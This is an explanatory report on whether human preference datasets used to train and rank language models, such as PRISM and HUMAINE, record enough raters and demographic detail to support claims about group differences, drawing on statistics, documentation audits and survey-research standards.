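# Are preference datasets large and well documented enough to detect real group differences?

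## What preference datasets are, and what a group difference in them would be

A preference dataset contains prompts, AI systems' responses to them, and human judgments about which response is better. Companies use these datasets to train large language models, the systems behind chatbots like ChatGPT, and public leaderboards use them to rank models. The people who judge the responses are called raters here, though many papers call them annotators, labellers or participants. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) calls the datasets "survey-like". Like someone taking a survey, a rater reads a question and picks one answer from a short list.

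Some datasets also record a rater's country, age, party or ethnicity. Researchers have used these records to argue that conservatives and liberals, or Indians and Americans, want different things from AI. These claims are about whole populations, but the evidence comes from the raters who took part. How well it supports the claims depends on how many raters there were, how they were recruited, and what they were shown.

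### From a prompt to a score

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), an introduction to the field for statisticians, includes a judgment from PRISM, a 2024 dataset that links each rating to a profile of its rater. Given a prompt about who the president of South Africa was, one model answered Jacob Zuma, while GPT-4 answered Cyril Ramaphosa and advised checking a recent source. The rater preferred GPT-4's answer. For training, this judgment is reduced to a prompt, a preferred response and a rejected one.

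Collection methods vary more than this record suggests. In *Preference Data*, a chapter of a textbook on training with human feedback, Lambert separates ratings, where a rater scores one response alone, from rankings, where a rater puts several in order. Raters who rank responses often also record how much better one is than another. A five-point scale runs from "A much better" through a tie to "B much better", while one of Anthropic's early interfaces had eight points and therefore no tie. Developers usually discard this detail by reducing the answer to a binary label before they fit a reward model to it. Lambert adds that the chosen response is only better than the alternatives on the screen, and all of the responses may be wrong.

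The standard tool for turning choices into scores is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. It gives every response a number, the reward, and makes the chance that a rater chooses A over B depend on the gap between the two rewards:

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

If A has a reward of 1.2 and B a reward of 0.8, the gap is 0.4 and the formula gives 0.60, so about 60 choices in 100 should go to A. Rewards of 11.2 and 10.8 would predict the same choices. As Liu and colleagues note, comparisons identify only the differences between rewards. Fitting reverses the calculation, so 60 choices in 100 for A imply a gap of ln(60/40), or about 0.41.

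Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a reward model so that its rewards make the recorded choices as probable as possible. It then adjusts the language model towards responses with high rewards, with a penalty for moving too far from the original model.

A leaderboard such as LMArena, where visitors vote between two models' answers, applies the same formula with one number per model instead of one per response. The formula has no term for the rater in either use. When two people disagree, the fit treats their disagreement as noise around a common reward, unless someone fits their groups separately. Lambert's *Lecture 8* slides, which accompany the textbook, list "Is disagreement noise or signal?" among the field's open questions.

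### Four findings that go by the same name

Papers report at least four different things as a group difference, and one can exist without the others.

The simplest group difference is a difference in average scores. In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) asked 1,095 people in the United States and Germany to rate responses from one pool of 1,761 prompt-response pairs on five-point scales. They report that men rated responses 18% less toxic than women did. (The figure comes from an ordinal regression, so it most likely describes the odds of a higher rating, not a score 18% lower.) Groups can differ in this way and still agree about which response is better. Suppose one group gives response A 80 points out of 100 and response B 70, while another group gives them 60 and 50. The groups' averages differ by 20 points, but both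 prefer A by 10 points, and a developer who converts the scores into binary labels gets identical data from both.

Comparing how groups choose between the same responses comes closest to measuring what people mean when they say that groups want different things from AI. Zhang and colleagues did this with 15,000 people, whom the polling company YouGov recruited in samples representative of the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person saw 20 of 60 prompts and chose among four responses to each. One response was a language model's default answer. The researchers curated the other three so that two stood at opposite ends of a value dimension, such as traditional against secular, and one lay in between. Since everyone chose from the same sets, in translation, a gap between Brazil and France cannot be due to Brazilians asking harder questions.

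Fixed sets of responses can hide a difference between groups. Zhang and colleagues imagine a user who writes about struggling with a loss. One population would prefer an answer that draws on faith and another would prefer a secular one, but if every candidate response is secular, their recorded preferences will be similar. When the researchers sampled responses from 21 models in the ordinary way, on average only 15% of the sets of four contained at least one response that leaned towards traditional values.

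A difference in model rankings is further removed from any single choice. Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026), in *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*, collected comparisons of 28 models from 23,404 people in the United States and Britain. A model's rank within an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places on average, compared with 1.5 places for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. But when several models have nearly equal scores, a tiny change in scores can move one of them several places, and many of the lower-ranked models on this leaderboard were statistically indistinguishable.

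The raters in that study also chose their own topics, which is another possible source of spurious group differences. Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024), in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, give a hypothetical example in which men ask more about aliens and GPT-4 is poor on that topic. Men would then appear to like GPT-4 less than women do, even if men and women who asked the same question would judge its answer alike.

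Researchers sometimes report group differences in the topics people raise. Kirk and colleagues sorted the opening prompts in PRISM into 22 topics and found that older people talked about elections and travel more than younger people did, and that people from every other region asked about abortion less often than Americans. Of the coefficients they estimated for identity, 11% were significant at the 1% level. Chance alone would produce about 1%, so at least some of these differences are probably real. But they are differences in what people talk about with a chatbot, and they don't show which responses people would prefer to a given question.

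### Survey opinions are a different measurement

A difference in moral or political opinion is not one of these four things, though the literature sometimes treats it as one. The best-known case is OpinionQA, a dataset that Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues introduced in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (2023). It has 1,498 multiple-choice questions, on subjects from guns to privacy, taken from the Pew Research Center's American Trends Panel polls. The researchers put each question to nine language models, recorded the probability each model gave to each answer option, and compared those probabilities with the answers of the American public and of 60 demographic groups. On most topics, the models differed from the public about as much as Democrats and Republicans differ from each other on climate change.

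The people in OpinionQA answered Pew's survey questions. None of them judged an AI response for the dataset, so it has no raters of AI responses and no preferences over them. Petrova and colleagues nevertheless cite it as "direct empirical evidence that rater demographics significantly impact preferences for LLM behaviour".

People who disagree about gun control may prefer different chatbot answers about it, but a supporter and an opponent may also both want the arguments on each side. Santurkar and colleagues leave open whether a match on multiple-choice questions extends to open-ended conversation. PRISM also gives some reason for caution. Its raters stated how much they cared about qualities such as factuality and creativity in an AI system before they talked to any model. Kirk and colleagues found that these statements correlated only weakly with the ratings the same people later gave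 on those qualities in conversation, perhaps because of the particular conversations, models or task design. If people's stated wishes about AI predict their judgments of it so poorly, their views on abortion are an even less certain guide to those judgments.

The word "preference" in a paper's title does not show which kind of data the paper uses. For example, *Demographic Pluralism* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) sets out to model "human preference distributions", and it predicts how people in 131 countries answered 2,088 survey questions.

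*PLURAL* (Agarwal, Shukla and colleagues, 2026) is a borderline case. It is built from the answers of 2,000 respondents to the Integrated Values Survey, 100 in each of 20 countries. Language models turned each person's answers into everyday scenarios, each with one response that fitted the answers and one that went against them, producing about 500,000 triplets in exactly the format that training requires. The respondents never saw the responses, so the preference in each triplet is a language model's inference from what they told an interviewer. A classifier that had to pick a respondent's country out of five was right 89.4% of the time from the survey answers and 78.0% of the time from the synthetic preferences. National differences in opinion therefore remain in the data, but this does not establish that Japanese or Brazilian users would choose the responses written for them. Agarwal and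 colleagues recruited 176 human evaluators, but asked them which response was more typical of their country's values, not which one they preferred.

### Sixty out of a hundred against fifty out of a hundred

Even with the right kind of data, a gap between two groups of raters may be due to chance. Suppose 100 raters from the north of a country and 100 from the south each compare the same two responses once, and 60 northerners and 50 southerners choose response A. That gap alone doesn't establish that northerners in general prefer A more than southerners do.

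A different hundred northerners would probably not have split exactly 60 to 40. This variation from one sample to the next is sampling error, and the standard error measures its typical size. For the difference between two proportions it is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.6 \times 0.4}{100} + \frac{0.5 \times 0.5}{100}} = 0.07,$$

or 7 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval reaches 1.96 standard errors to either side of the observed difference, and intervals built this way contain the true difference in about 95% of repeated samples. The interval in this case is 10 ± 13.7 points, which runs from −3.7 to +23.7. Zero lies inside it. The data are compatible with no difference between the regions, and equally with a northern lead of more than 20 points.

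A difference is statistically significant at the 5% level if a gap at least that large would appear in fewer than 5% of samples from two identical populations. A gap of at least 10 points would appear in about 16% of such samples, so a 10-point difference would not be significant.

Effect size is separate from statistical significance, and adding raters does not increase it. The usual measure, d, divides the difference between two group averages by the standard deviation between raters. For a yes-or-no choice that splits near the middle, the standard deviation is about 0.5, so a 10-point difference gives a d of 0.10/0.5, or 0.2, which by convention counts as small. With 1,000 raters in each region and the same percentages, the interval would narrow to between 5.7 and 14.3 points and the result would be clearly significant, but d would still be 0.2.

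Power is the probability that a study finds a difference of a given size when that difference exists. If the north really leads by 10 points, a study with 100 raters per region has a power of about 30%. Reaching the usual target of 80% would take nearly 400 raters per region.

Null results are hard to interpret when a study has low statistical power. *Exploring Human Perceptions of AI Responses* (2025) asked raters to choose between ordinary responses to adversarial prompts and versions altered to reduce risk. Raters chose the altered version 66.8% of the time. The study found no statistically significant effect of location, language or experience, and interpreted this as a sign of a consistent preference across populations. Yet raters in its "Others" language group were 40% more likely to favour the altered responses. Since this gap was not significant, the groups may agree, or the comparison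 may have included too few people to detect a real difference.

The arithmetic above also assumes 200 different people, each drawn at random from one of the two regions. Ten northerners who gave ten judgments each would fill as many rows in the dataset as 100 who gave one each, but would usually provide much less information about the north.

### What depends on the answer

A developer who pools the two regions has 110 choices out of 200 for A, which gives a Bradley-Terry gap of 0.20. Fitting each region separately would give a gap of 0.41 in the north and zero in the south. The pooled gap is the better estimate for both regions if the difference between them is due to sampling chance, but it describes neither region if the difference is real.

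Pooling does more damage when one group is small. Suppose 54 of 90 majority raters choose A, but only 1 of 10 minority raters does. A wins 55 to 45, so the reward model favours A, and training pushes the language model towards a response that nine of the ten minority raters rejected. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) explains this with a voting rule called the Borda count. Reward learning on conflicting labels approximates a Borda score, which is the probability that the population prefers a response to a randomly drawn alternative. This score rewards broad acceptability over depth of support. *AllotNet* (2026), citing a 2023 result by Siththaranjan and colleagues, concludes that the top-scoring option can harm a minority.

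Group-specific models are the obvious remedy. *PAFO* (2026) starts from a reward model trained on everyone, which tends to pick up the majority's preferences, and then trains a copy further on each minority's data. Ali and colleagues fine-tuned separate models on different groups' ratings, and those trained on liberals' feedback scored 5.0 percentage points higher than those trained on conservatives' feedback. Two models trained on random halves of a single group would also differ somewhat, so such a gap is evidence of a difference between liberals and conservatives only to the extent that it exceeds that baseline. Splitting the data also leaves each model with fewer raters, and if the groups do not really differ, the resulting product treats sampling error as a group difference.

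The same choice arises with leaderboards. Khalaf, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries*, split LMArena's votes by the language of the prompt. On the pooled votes, their baseline method, which finds a mix of models that no rival beats on average, put all its weight on Gemini 2.5 Pro, although that model did markedly worse in some languages. A method that maximised the lowest win rate across languages spread its weight over four models. People who write in different languages also write different prompts, so the split cannot isolate what speakers of each language prefer. Any search for the worst-served group also tends to pick groups with small samples, because their win rates are more likely to be extreme by chance.

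## What the datasets record about who gave the ratings

An analyst can split LMArena's votes by language because each prompt shows which language the voter used. Comparing raters by age, religion or political party requires asking them about themselves and linking their answers to their ratings. Three of the best-known early studies of human feedback each have demographic answers from fewer than 30 people. Newer datasets have thousands of raters, but each lacks some information needed to compare groups.

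### From 21 respondents to thousands

Kirk and colleagues compared PRISM's raters with those of five early studies. Stiennon and colleagues, who trained an OpenAI model to summarise text, had demographics for 21 raters. OpenAI used 40 raters for InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT, and 19 of them gave their demographics. Anthropic described the 28 raters who supplied more than 80% of the feedback in its dataset of helpful and harmless dialogue. In another Anthropic study, Ganguli and colleagues asked people to try to provoke a model into harmful answers, and 115 of the 324 participants gave demographics. DeepMind's study of Sparrow, a dialogue agent, had the most respondents, at 533.

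Percentages make these groups look larger than they are. The InstructGPT figures come to eleven Asian raters, six white, three Hispanic and two Black, with some people in more than one category. Four raters lived in the Philippines, four in Bangladesh, three in the United States and one in each of seven other countries. Anthropic's 28 raters all lived in the United States, and 19 were white, three Asian, one Black and one Hispanic. Comparing Black and white raters in that group would mean comparing one person with 19, and no statistical method can separate that person's taste from the taste of Black Americans in general.

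Non-response is also a problem. About 82% of the people who answered Ganguli and colleagues' demographic questions were white, but 209 participants didn't answer, so the white share of the whole pool could in principle be anywhere from 29% to 94%.

Later datasets are much larger. PRISM has profiles of 1,500 people. Zhang and colleagues released Community Alignment, a set of 233,319 comparisons by raters balanced on age, gender and ethnicity, in the same five countries as their separate YouGov survey. The dataset's repository lists more than 3,000 raters. HUMAINE, the dataset behind Petrova and colleagues' model rankings, has grown since their paper. Prolific, the research platform that runs it, later reported nearly 27,000 raters.

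In the table, a group is usable if it has at least 30 raters, which is a lenient threshold. If each member of two 30-person groups chose once between the same two responses, the 95% confidence interval for the difference between the groups' preference rates would extend about 25 percentage points either way.

| Dataset | Raters with demographics | Where they lived | Attributes reported | Smallest usable group |
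|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stiennon and colleagues | 21 | Mostly the US | Gender, age, ethnicity, education, country | None |
| InstructGPT | 19 of 40 | Ten countries | Gender, age, ethnicity, education, country | None |
| Anthropic helpful-harmless | 28 main raters | US | As above, plus sexual orientation | None |
| Ganguli and colleagues | 115 of 324 | US | As above, plus sexual orientation | 39 (aged 35–44) |
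| Sparrow | 533 | UK | As above, plus sexual orientation | About 43 (Asian) |
| PRISM | 1,500 | 38 countries | Age, gender, ethnicity, religion, education, employment, marital status, English proficiency, countries of birth and residence | 31 (Muslim) |
| Community Alignment | More than 3,000 | US, France, Italy, Brazil, India | At least age, gender, ethnicity and country | About 600 per country on average |
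| HUMAINE | 23,404 | US, UK | Age, ethnicity, political affiliation, country | At least 1,848 comparisons per group; number of people not given |

Some well-known datasets don't fit into the table. Chatbot Arena (now LMArena) has collected a very large number of votes, but Petrova and colleagues describe its users as self-selected and anonymous. OpenAssistant, an open collection of conversations, made its demographic questions optional, so it has the same non-response problem as InstructGPT. Google's DICES has much better records. According to TensorFlow's dataset catalogue, analysts can break down its ratings by region, ethnicity, age group and gender, and several raters judged each conversation. But they judged whether a chatbot conversation was safe, not which of several responses they preferred.

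Demographics are also of limited use without a rater ID, an arbitrary code that shows which ratings came from the same person. PRISM uses such a code to link every conversation to one person's survey answers, so an analyst can tell whether six conversations came from one Chilean student or six. Community Alignment also has many conversations per rater, which Zhang and colleagues offer as a resource for personalisation research.

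HUMAINE's public file of comparisons has no rater ID. For each choice, it lists the rater's age, ethnic group, political affiliation (blank in some rows) and country, along with a code for the conversation. People could take part more than once. Petrova and colleagues ran a separate tournament for each of 22 demographic groups, so a Hispanic Democrat aged 18 to 34 could enter three, and raters could also return in later batches. Two rows that each list a white Labour voter aged 47 may therefore come from one person or two. An outside analyst checking a group difference cannot tell which, although Petrova and colleagues had the information to do so.

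### PRISM's groups, counted

PRISM is the dataset researchers most often call diverse, and Kirk and colleagues published its composition in unusual detail. They grouped raters into regions by country of birth.

| Region of birth | Raters | Who they were |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 338 | |
| Europe, without the UK | 313 | No country above 19 |
| United Kingdom | 292 | |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | 146 | Mexico 69, Chile 63, Brazil 1 |
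| Australia and New Zealand | 129 | Australia 65, New Zealand 64 |
| Africa | 118 | South Africa 91, Nigeria 19 |
| Asia | 60 | India, Japan and South Korea 9 each, China 4 |
| Northern America, without the US | 50 | Canada 50 |
| Middle East | 50 | Israel 47, Turkey 2, Kuwait 1 |

(One rater came from Tonga, and three did not give a country.)

Most of the regional names are too broad for the people they cover. The Middle East group is 94% Israeli, so its preferences are evidence about Israelis but tell us almost nothing about Egyptians or Saudis. Mexicans and Chileans make up 90% of the Latin American group. The Asian group's 60 members, by contrast, come from 15 places as different as Japan, Pakistan and Kazakhstan, with no more than nine people from any one place, so their average doesn't describe any actual population.

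Some PRISM raters also lived outside the country where they were born. Nine were born in India and 19 in Nigeria, but none of the 1,500 raters lived in either country. Using PRISM to compare Indians with Americans would therefore mean comparing nine emigrants with 338 Americans.

Of the 1,500 people who filled in the survey, 762 were non-religious, 487 Christian, 42 Jewish, 31 Muslim, 12 Buddhist and five Hindu. By ethnicity, 969 were white, 122 Black, 122 Hispanic, 95 Asian and 14 Middle Eastern or Arab. These counts slightly overstate the number of people who rated anything, because 104 of the 1,500 never had a conversation with a model.

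The researchers partly created these categories themselves. Kirk and colleagues let people describe their ethnicity and religion in their own words, because no fixed list suits 75 countries. They received 264 different descriptions of ethnicity and 137 of religion. They first sorted these with GPT-4 Turbo, which made errors such as classing people who had answered "american" as white. Two of the researchers then checked every label, using Prolific's ethnicity records where these existed, and agreed on 94% of the ethnicity cases and 96% of the religion cases before discussion. They counted anyone who mentioned a religion as belonging to it, whether or not the person believed in it. Another team could reasonably have separated believers from people with a cultural tie, and would have counted a different number of Jews or Muslims.

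PRISM's demographic data don't include political affiliation, so they can't directly support a claim that the left and the right prefer different responses. Kirk and colleagues list political affiliation, along with education and income, among the characteristics that future samples should control for. PRISM's raters did write short descriptions of their values, and an analyst could try to infer their politics from these. The resulting groups would depend on how accurate the inference was and on who chose to mention politics.

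### What the wider field reports

PRISM's level of detail is rare. In *Who Annotates in NLP?*, Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) measured how much papers on natural language processing (NLP) disclose about the people who label and judge their data. They searched the main publication venues of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL) from 2018 to 2025, using 34 terms such as "human evaluation", and found 1,603 papers with human annotation that they could analyse. Because one paper may use crowdworkers for one task and its own authors for another, they counted tasks instead of papers and found 2,667.

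A language model did most of the reading. Twelve researchers first coded 41 papers by hand on 26 categories, which cost about €6,300 in staff time. At least two people coded each paper independently, then settled disagreements by discussion or with a third person's help. The team tested six language models against the agreed answers. The best, Gemini 3.1 Pro, matched them 79.9% of the time, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.606. (Alpha is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance.) Two people working independently agreed 79.2% of the time, with an alpha of 0.585. The model was about as reliable as a trained person, but neither was very reliable, partly because papers often describe their raters ambiguously.

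The next table gives the main results. The overall rates for demographic attributes and number of annotators come from adding the audit's counts for its two periods.

| Detail about the annotators | All tasks | 2018–2021 | 2022–2025 | Model's alpha |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How the authors recruited them | 90.4% | 86.9% | 91.7% | 0.384 |
| How many there were | 63.0% | 49.5% | 68.4% | 0.681 |
| Education | 39.9% | 22.2% | 47.0% | 0.597 |
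| Language proficiency | 24.0% | 17.6% | 26.2% | 0.641 |
| Training for the task | 18.7% | 12.9% | 21.0% | 0.693 |
| Country of residence | 13.9% | 11.9% | 14.7% | 0.529 |
| Gender | 6.2% | 1.0% | 8.3% | 0.872 |
| Age | 5.4% | 0.8% | 7.3% | 0.858 |
| Country of origin | 2.2% | 0.5% | 2.9% | 0.653 |
| Political orientation | 0.6% | 0.1% | 0.7% | 1.000 |

For 37% of tasks, the paper does not state how many people did the work, and without that number a reader can't calculate how precise a group comparison is. Papers give the number of items each person handled for only about 23% of tasks, though a reader can sometimes work it out from the other figures. They report political orientation for 15 of the 2,667 tasks.

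Several of these rates make reporting look better than it is. Recruitment has the highest rate and the least reliable coding, since the model disagreed with the settled answer in about 41% of the test tasks. In many of those cases, the model may have confused types of recruit, such as students and crowdworkers, which wouldn't change whether the paper had reported anything. But the bar for reporting is also low, because a paper counts if it mentions "crowdworkers" without naming a platform, a country or a selection rule.

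The education figure needs a larger correction. Kunilovskaya and colleagues told the model to mark education as reported whenever a paper described its annotators as experts, reasoning that expertise implies a qualification. The model classed the annotators as experts in 855 tasks. If it always followed the instruction, only about 209 of the 1,064 tasks in the education row, or 8% of all tasks, reported education in some other way. That would put education close to gender and age. The perfect score for political orientation is uninformative too, because none of the hand-coded papers reported it and the correct answer was always "no".

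Low reporting rates don't always indicate a fault. A paper that has people mark the verbs in sentences doesn't need to report their politics. Reporting matters more for subjective or social tasks, such as those on hate speech, humour and political stance, where annotators' backgrounds may affect their answers. Papers on these topics reported annotators' demographics somewhat more often, but their reporting overall was not systematically better.

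Reporting improved over the eight years. Kunilovskaya and colleagues scored each task by the share of applicable details that its paper reported. The score rose steadily from 2018 to 2021. In 2022 the ACL venues introduced the Responsible NLP Checklist, which asks authors to reflect on their data, annotation and ethics. The score rose modestly that year and then grew more slowly than the earlier trend would have predicted. The researchers suggest that the checklist may have formalised habits that were already spreading, partly because NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, had introduced a similar one in 2021. Four years of data on each side of the change are too few to establish what effect the checklist had.

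Papers that use people to evaluate a model's output disclose less about recruitment, pay, training and quality control than papers that build a dataset. Reporting improved more slowly for both kinds of task from about the same time, so the slowdown in the average probably wasn't due only to the rapid growth in evaluation tasks after 2022. Weak reporting of evaluations matters for group differences because claims such as "users prefer our model" are usually based on these evaluations.

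The audit is limited evidence about preference datasets in particular. Only 353 of its tasks, about 13%, asked people to compare or rank items, and it leaves out the general machine-learning conferences. Its search terms favour papers that mention human annotation in the title or abstract, so the true rates may be lower. It also measures only what authors reported, which may be less than they collected.

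### What documentation templates ask for

Researchers have proposed several standard forms for recording this information. For PRISM, Kirk and colleagues completed a data statement, a form that Bender and Friedman introduced in 2018. It has sections on why the creators collected the data, which language varieties the data contains, who produced the text, who annotated it, the circumstances of collection, the characteristics of the text and the quality of the recording. The PRISM raters wrote the prompts, so the people who produced the text and the people who annotated it are the same.

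The form is useful partly because it prompts authors to report gaps and accidents. Under language variety, Kirk and colleagues say they have no information on which kinds of English their raters used. Under recording quality, they report that two cyberattacks interrupted some raters' sessions, and that most of these raters returned hours or days later to finish.

*Datasheets for Datasets* (Gebru et al., 2021) includes questions about a dataset that range from its purpose and composition to its distribution and maintenance. Two of them are directly relevant to group comparisons. One is whether the dataset identifies subpopulations, for example by age or gender, and how they are distributed within it. The other is whether anyone could identify individuals from the data.

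CrowdWorkSheets, which Díaz and colleagues proposed in 2022, concentrates on the annotators. Its questions for dataset creators cover whether the task is subjective, whose perspectives they sought and why, which platform they used and how they paid people. They also cover the annotators' aggregate demographic statistics and how individual answers relate to the published labels. That last question matters for preference data because a dataset that contains only a majority label lacks the disagreement that a group comparison would examine.

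A well-documented dataset can still have too few people from a group to support claims about that group. PRISM's documentation is among the most thorough in the field, but the dataset includes only nine people born in India. Readers can learn this from the documentation before relying on a claim about Indians.

### Whether publishing demographics endangers raters

More detailed records also put raters' privacy at risk. PRISM's conversations cover abortion, religion, immigration, disputes at work and intimate relationships. Each conversation is linked to a profile of the rater who wrote it, and 23 countries of birth appear only once among the 1,500 raters. Only one rater was born in Kuwait, so a colleague who knew that this person had taken part might be able to read their views on all of these subjects. In some countries, a political or religious label can put someone at risk even without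 a transcript.

Kirk and colleagues took considerable precautions to protect participants' privacy. They replaced names with codes, gave a "prefer not to say" option for every demographic question, and told participants before they began that the data would become public. Participants had 14 days to withdraw. The researchers used software to search the text for personal details, read all 167 participant-written passages it flagged, and found no real cases. The terms of use forbid attempts to identify anyone, but the researchers acknowledge that participants could still be identified. Kunilovskaya and colleagues want much fuller reporting, but warn that it should not push researchers to collect sensitive information that is unnecessary or unsafe to hold.

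Privacy is a good reason to limit what researchers publish about each individual, but a much weaker reason to withhold totals. Researchers who claim a difference between Muslims and Christians must already have recorded religion. Unless the group is tiny, they can report how many Muslims took part, how many ratings they gave and how they were recruited without identifying anybody. Most of the details missing from the papers in the audit are of this kind.

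Individual records are a harder case because outside analysts need them to check a result. A rater ID adds some privacy risk because it links everything one person said. The risk is greatest when the dataset includes full conversations, as PRISM does. HUMAINE's public files contain choices and descriptions of the conversations but no transcripts, so an ID would reveal less. However, the files list exact ages alongside ethnicity, party and country. Replacing exact ages with age bands and adding a rater ID would probably protect people better and be more useful for statistics, since Petrova and colleagues analysed age in three bands anyway.

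Privacy and statistics both give reasons to leave very small groups out of the public record. A single rater born in Kuwait is easy to identify and can't support any conclusion about Kuwaitis, so an analyst loses almost nothing when the country is removed. Dataset creators usually replace it with a broader category. They then need to state what the category contains, or readers will mistake 47 Israelis, two people from Turkey and one from Kuwait for a sample of the Middle East.

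## How raters are recruited, judged by the standards of survey research

A dataset can misrepresent a country even if it fully describes the 300 raters recruited there. People who rate AI responses have usually chosen to do so, and they may want different things from AI than people in the same country who never considered it. Survey researchers have studied this kind of self-selection for decades, so their standards are a good test of how preference datasets recruit raters.

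In *Human-Centered Data Collection for Machine Learning*, a short course for survey researchers, Eckman, Gordon and Kreuter (2026) apply the total survey error framework to data labelling. The framework covers everything that can make a survey's estimate differ from the true figure in a population. One side of it concerns measurement, or whether the answers are accurate. In an experiment they describe, the share of labels marking offensive language ranged from 52% to 59% across five designs of the labelling task.

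The other side concerns representation, which can fail in three ways:

- Coverage error arises when the list that researchers recruit from leaves people out. A platform's list of workers omits everyone who never signed up.
- Sampling error is the luck of the draw, which confidence intervals measure.
- Nonresponse error arises when the people who decline or drop out would have answered differently from those who stay.

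People missing from a sample bias an estimate only if their absence is related to how they would have answered. A survey about free time tends to miss busy people, so it overstates how much free time people have. A preference dataset has the same weakness if enthusiasm for AI affects both who volunteers and which responses they like.

### Probability samples and the usual substitutes

Survey researchers judge other sampling methods against the probability sample. They draw it at random from a list that covers nearly everyone, such as a register of addresses, so they know each person's chance of selection. The World Values Survey aims for this standard by sampling from all adults living in a country. It conducts most interviews face to face and typically includes at least 1,200 people per country. Some people refuse, so it has nonresponse error too. But nobody can join by volunteering, and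 the survey can reach people who have no internet connection or have never used a chatbot.

Raters for preference datasets are rarely recruited this way. AI companies often hire contractors instead. OpenAI found InstructGPT's raters through Upwork, a freelancing site, and Scale AI, a labelling company. Coyne (2026) recounts in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* that OpenAI chose them partly for their agreement with its own researchers, and counted agreement below 75% against a candidate. Pollsters try hard to avoid selecting people by their answers, though OpenAI had a reason for doing so.

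Workers on crowdwork platforms such as Prolific select themselves twice, first by signing up and then by choosing which paid studies to take. Eckman and colleagues cite research showing that crowdworkers are younger, better educated and poorer than the general population, and spend more time at home and alone. LMArena's voters also select themselves, but no list exists of the people who could have voted, so nobody can calculate who is missing.

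Commercial panels are closer to a conventional poll. A company such as YouGov keeps a large pool of people who have agreed to take surveys, then selects among them so that the sample resembles the population. Zhang and colleagues ran a survey of 15,000 people alongside Community Alignment, using samples that matched each country on age, gender, education and region, and on race in the United States. The samples may still differ from the population in other ways. For example, the Indian participants read the material in Hindi or English, so people who read only Tamil could not take part.

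All four methods produce opt-in samples, which vary in quality. Eckman and colleagues reproduce a 2016 comparison in which the Pew Research Center checked several online samples against 20 known figures. Pew's own probability-based panel was off by an average of 7.8 percentage points, while two of the opt-in samples were off by 5.8 and 8.1 points. In a 2023 comparison, Pew found that opt-in samples had about twice the error of probability-based panels. An opt-in sample can therefore be accurate, but its users usually cannot tell without an outside benchmark, and no census or official statistic provides one for preferences between AI responses.

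### How PRISM found its raters

Kirk and colleagues wanted demographic depth in two countries and geographic breadth elsewhere. They recruited on Prolific and admitted only fluent English speakers who, according to Prolific's records, lived in the country where they were born. That left 100,585 eligible workers, 69% of them in the United States or Britain. All 6,584 eligible workers in Africa were in South Africa, and Asia, excluding Israel, had only 32. A random draw of 1,500 people from this pool would have included about 1,040 from the United States or Britain and probably at most one from Asia outside Israel.

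The researchers therefore ran 33 separate studies: one for the United States, one for Britain, one for Asia as a whole and 30 for other single countries. They spread participant places across world regions, opened no more than 100 in any country except the United States and Britain, and balanced 25 of the studies by gender. This greatly reduced the imbalance between countries but did not change who was on the platform. Chile had 416 eligible workers, and the 65 people the researchers recruited there all did paid online studies in fluent English.

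For the United States and Britain, Kirk and colleagues bought Prolific's "representative" samples, which match a simplified census on age, gender and ethnicity and need at least 300 people. They opened 300 places in each country and ended with 386 participants in the American study and 341 in the British one. Some places expired during the cyberattacks on the project, and Prolific filled them with people from the same demographic groups. When the original participants came back, the researchers kept both them and their replacements.

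Prolific matches each characteristic separately, so a sample can have the right numbers of women and of Black people but too few Black women. It also gives places that fill slowly, such as those for people over 65, to other groups. Kirk and colleagues compared their samples with recent censuses and found that the American sample had too many white and middle-aged people and too few people in a combined "other" category that includes Hispanic Americans. The British sample was closer to the census.

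They then drew subsets with more accurate proportions, leaving 230 Americans and 243 Britons. Some combinations of age, gender and ethnicity were still off by up to about seven percentage points, or 10 to 15 people. The British subset had too few people over 65, and the American one still had too many white people. Resampling could not add Asian women aged 45 to 54, because there were none to draw from. Kirk and colleagues also point out that discarding people to match the census on three characteristics shrinks the sample, which makes the match on other characteristics less reliable.

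The initial screening was also imperfect. In PRISM's survey, 179 participants (12%) reported living outside their country of birth, although Prolific's records listed them as living in it.

### What pollsters have to disclose

Readers can find these faults because Kirk and colleagues published the details. The American Association for Public Opinion Research (AAPOR), the main professional body for American pollsters, makes this kind of publication a duty. AAPOR's *Disclosure Standards* (2026) require researchers to release enough information for others to review and verify their claims, at the same time as the results. The list of required items covers:

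- the data collection strategy, and who sponsored and conducted the research
- the questions, instructions and any materials that participants saw
- the population under study
- how the researchers generated and recruited the sample, with details of any panel and any eligibility screening
- the mode and dates of data collection
- the sample size and the participation rate
- whether and how they weighted the data
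- how they processed the data and checked its quality
- details of any interviewers or coders
- the measures and statistical models
- a general statement of the design's limitations

Romberg, Gummer and colleagues (2026), in *Hybrid Panels*, completed the full list for a study on Prolific, which shows that crowdwork research can comply. They surveyed people in Germany about joining a panel in which AI would answer some of the questions. They invited 6,032 eligible workers, of whom 1,260 started the survey. Of those, 1,201 finished, 45 left early and 14 ran out of time. They state that they did not weight the data, and that the sample is not a probability sample and is likely to be young, left-leaning and highly educated.

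About one in five of the people invited took part, but the rest did not necessarily refuse, because recruitment stopped when the places were full. Full disclosure also makes small errors visible, such as the different end dates for data collection in the main text (7 June) and the appendix (6 June).

The next table compares what three preference datasets disclose on five of the items.

| Item | PRISM | Community Alignment | InstructGPT |
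|---|---|---|---|
| Who conducted it | A team led from Oxford, with funders named | Meta | OpenAI |
| Population | English-speaking Prolific workers | Annotators in five countries | The contractors themselves |
| Recruitment | Eligible pool, screening rules, quotas and departures from them | Balanced on age, gender and ethnicity | Hiring channels and screening tests |
| Sample size | 1,500, of whom 1,396 rated responses | More than 3,000 | About 40, of whom 19 gave demographics |
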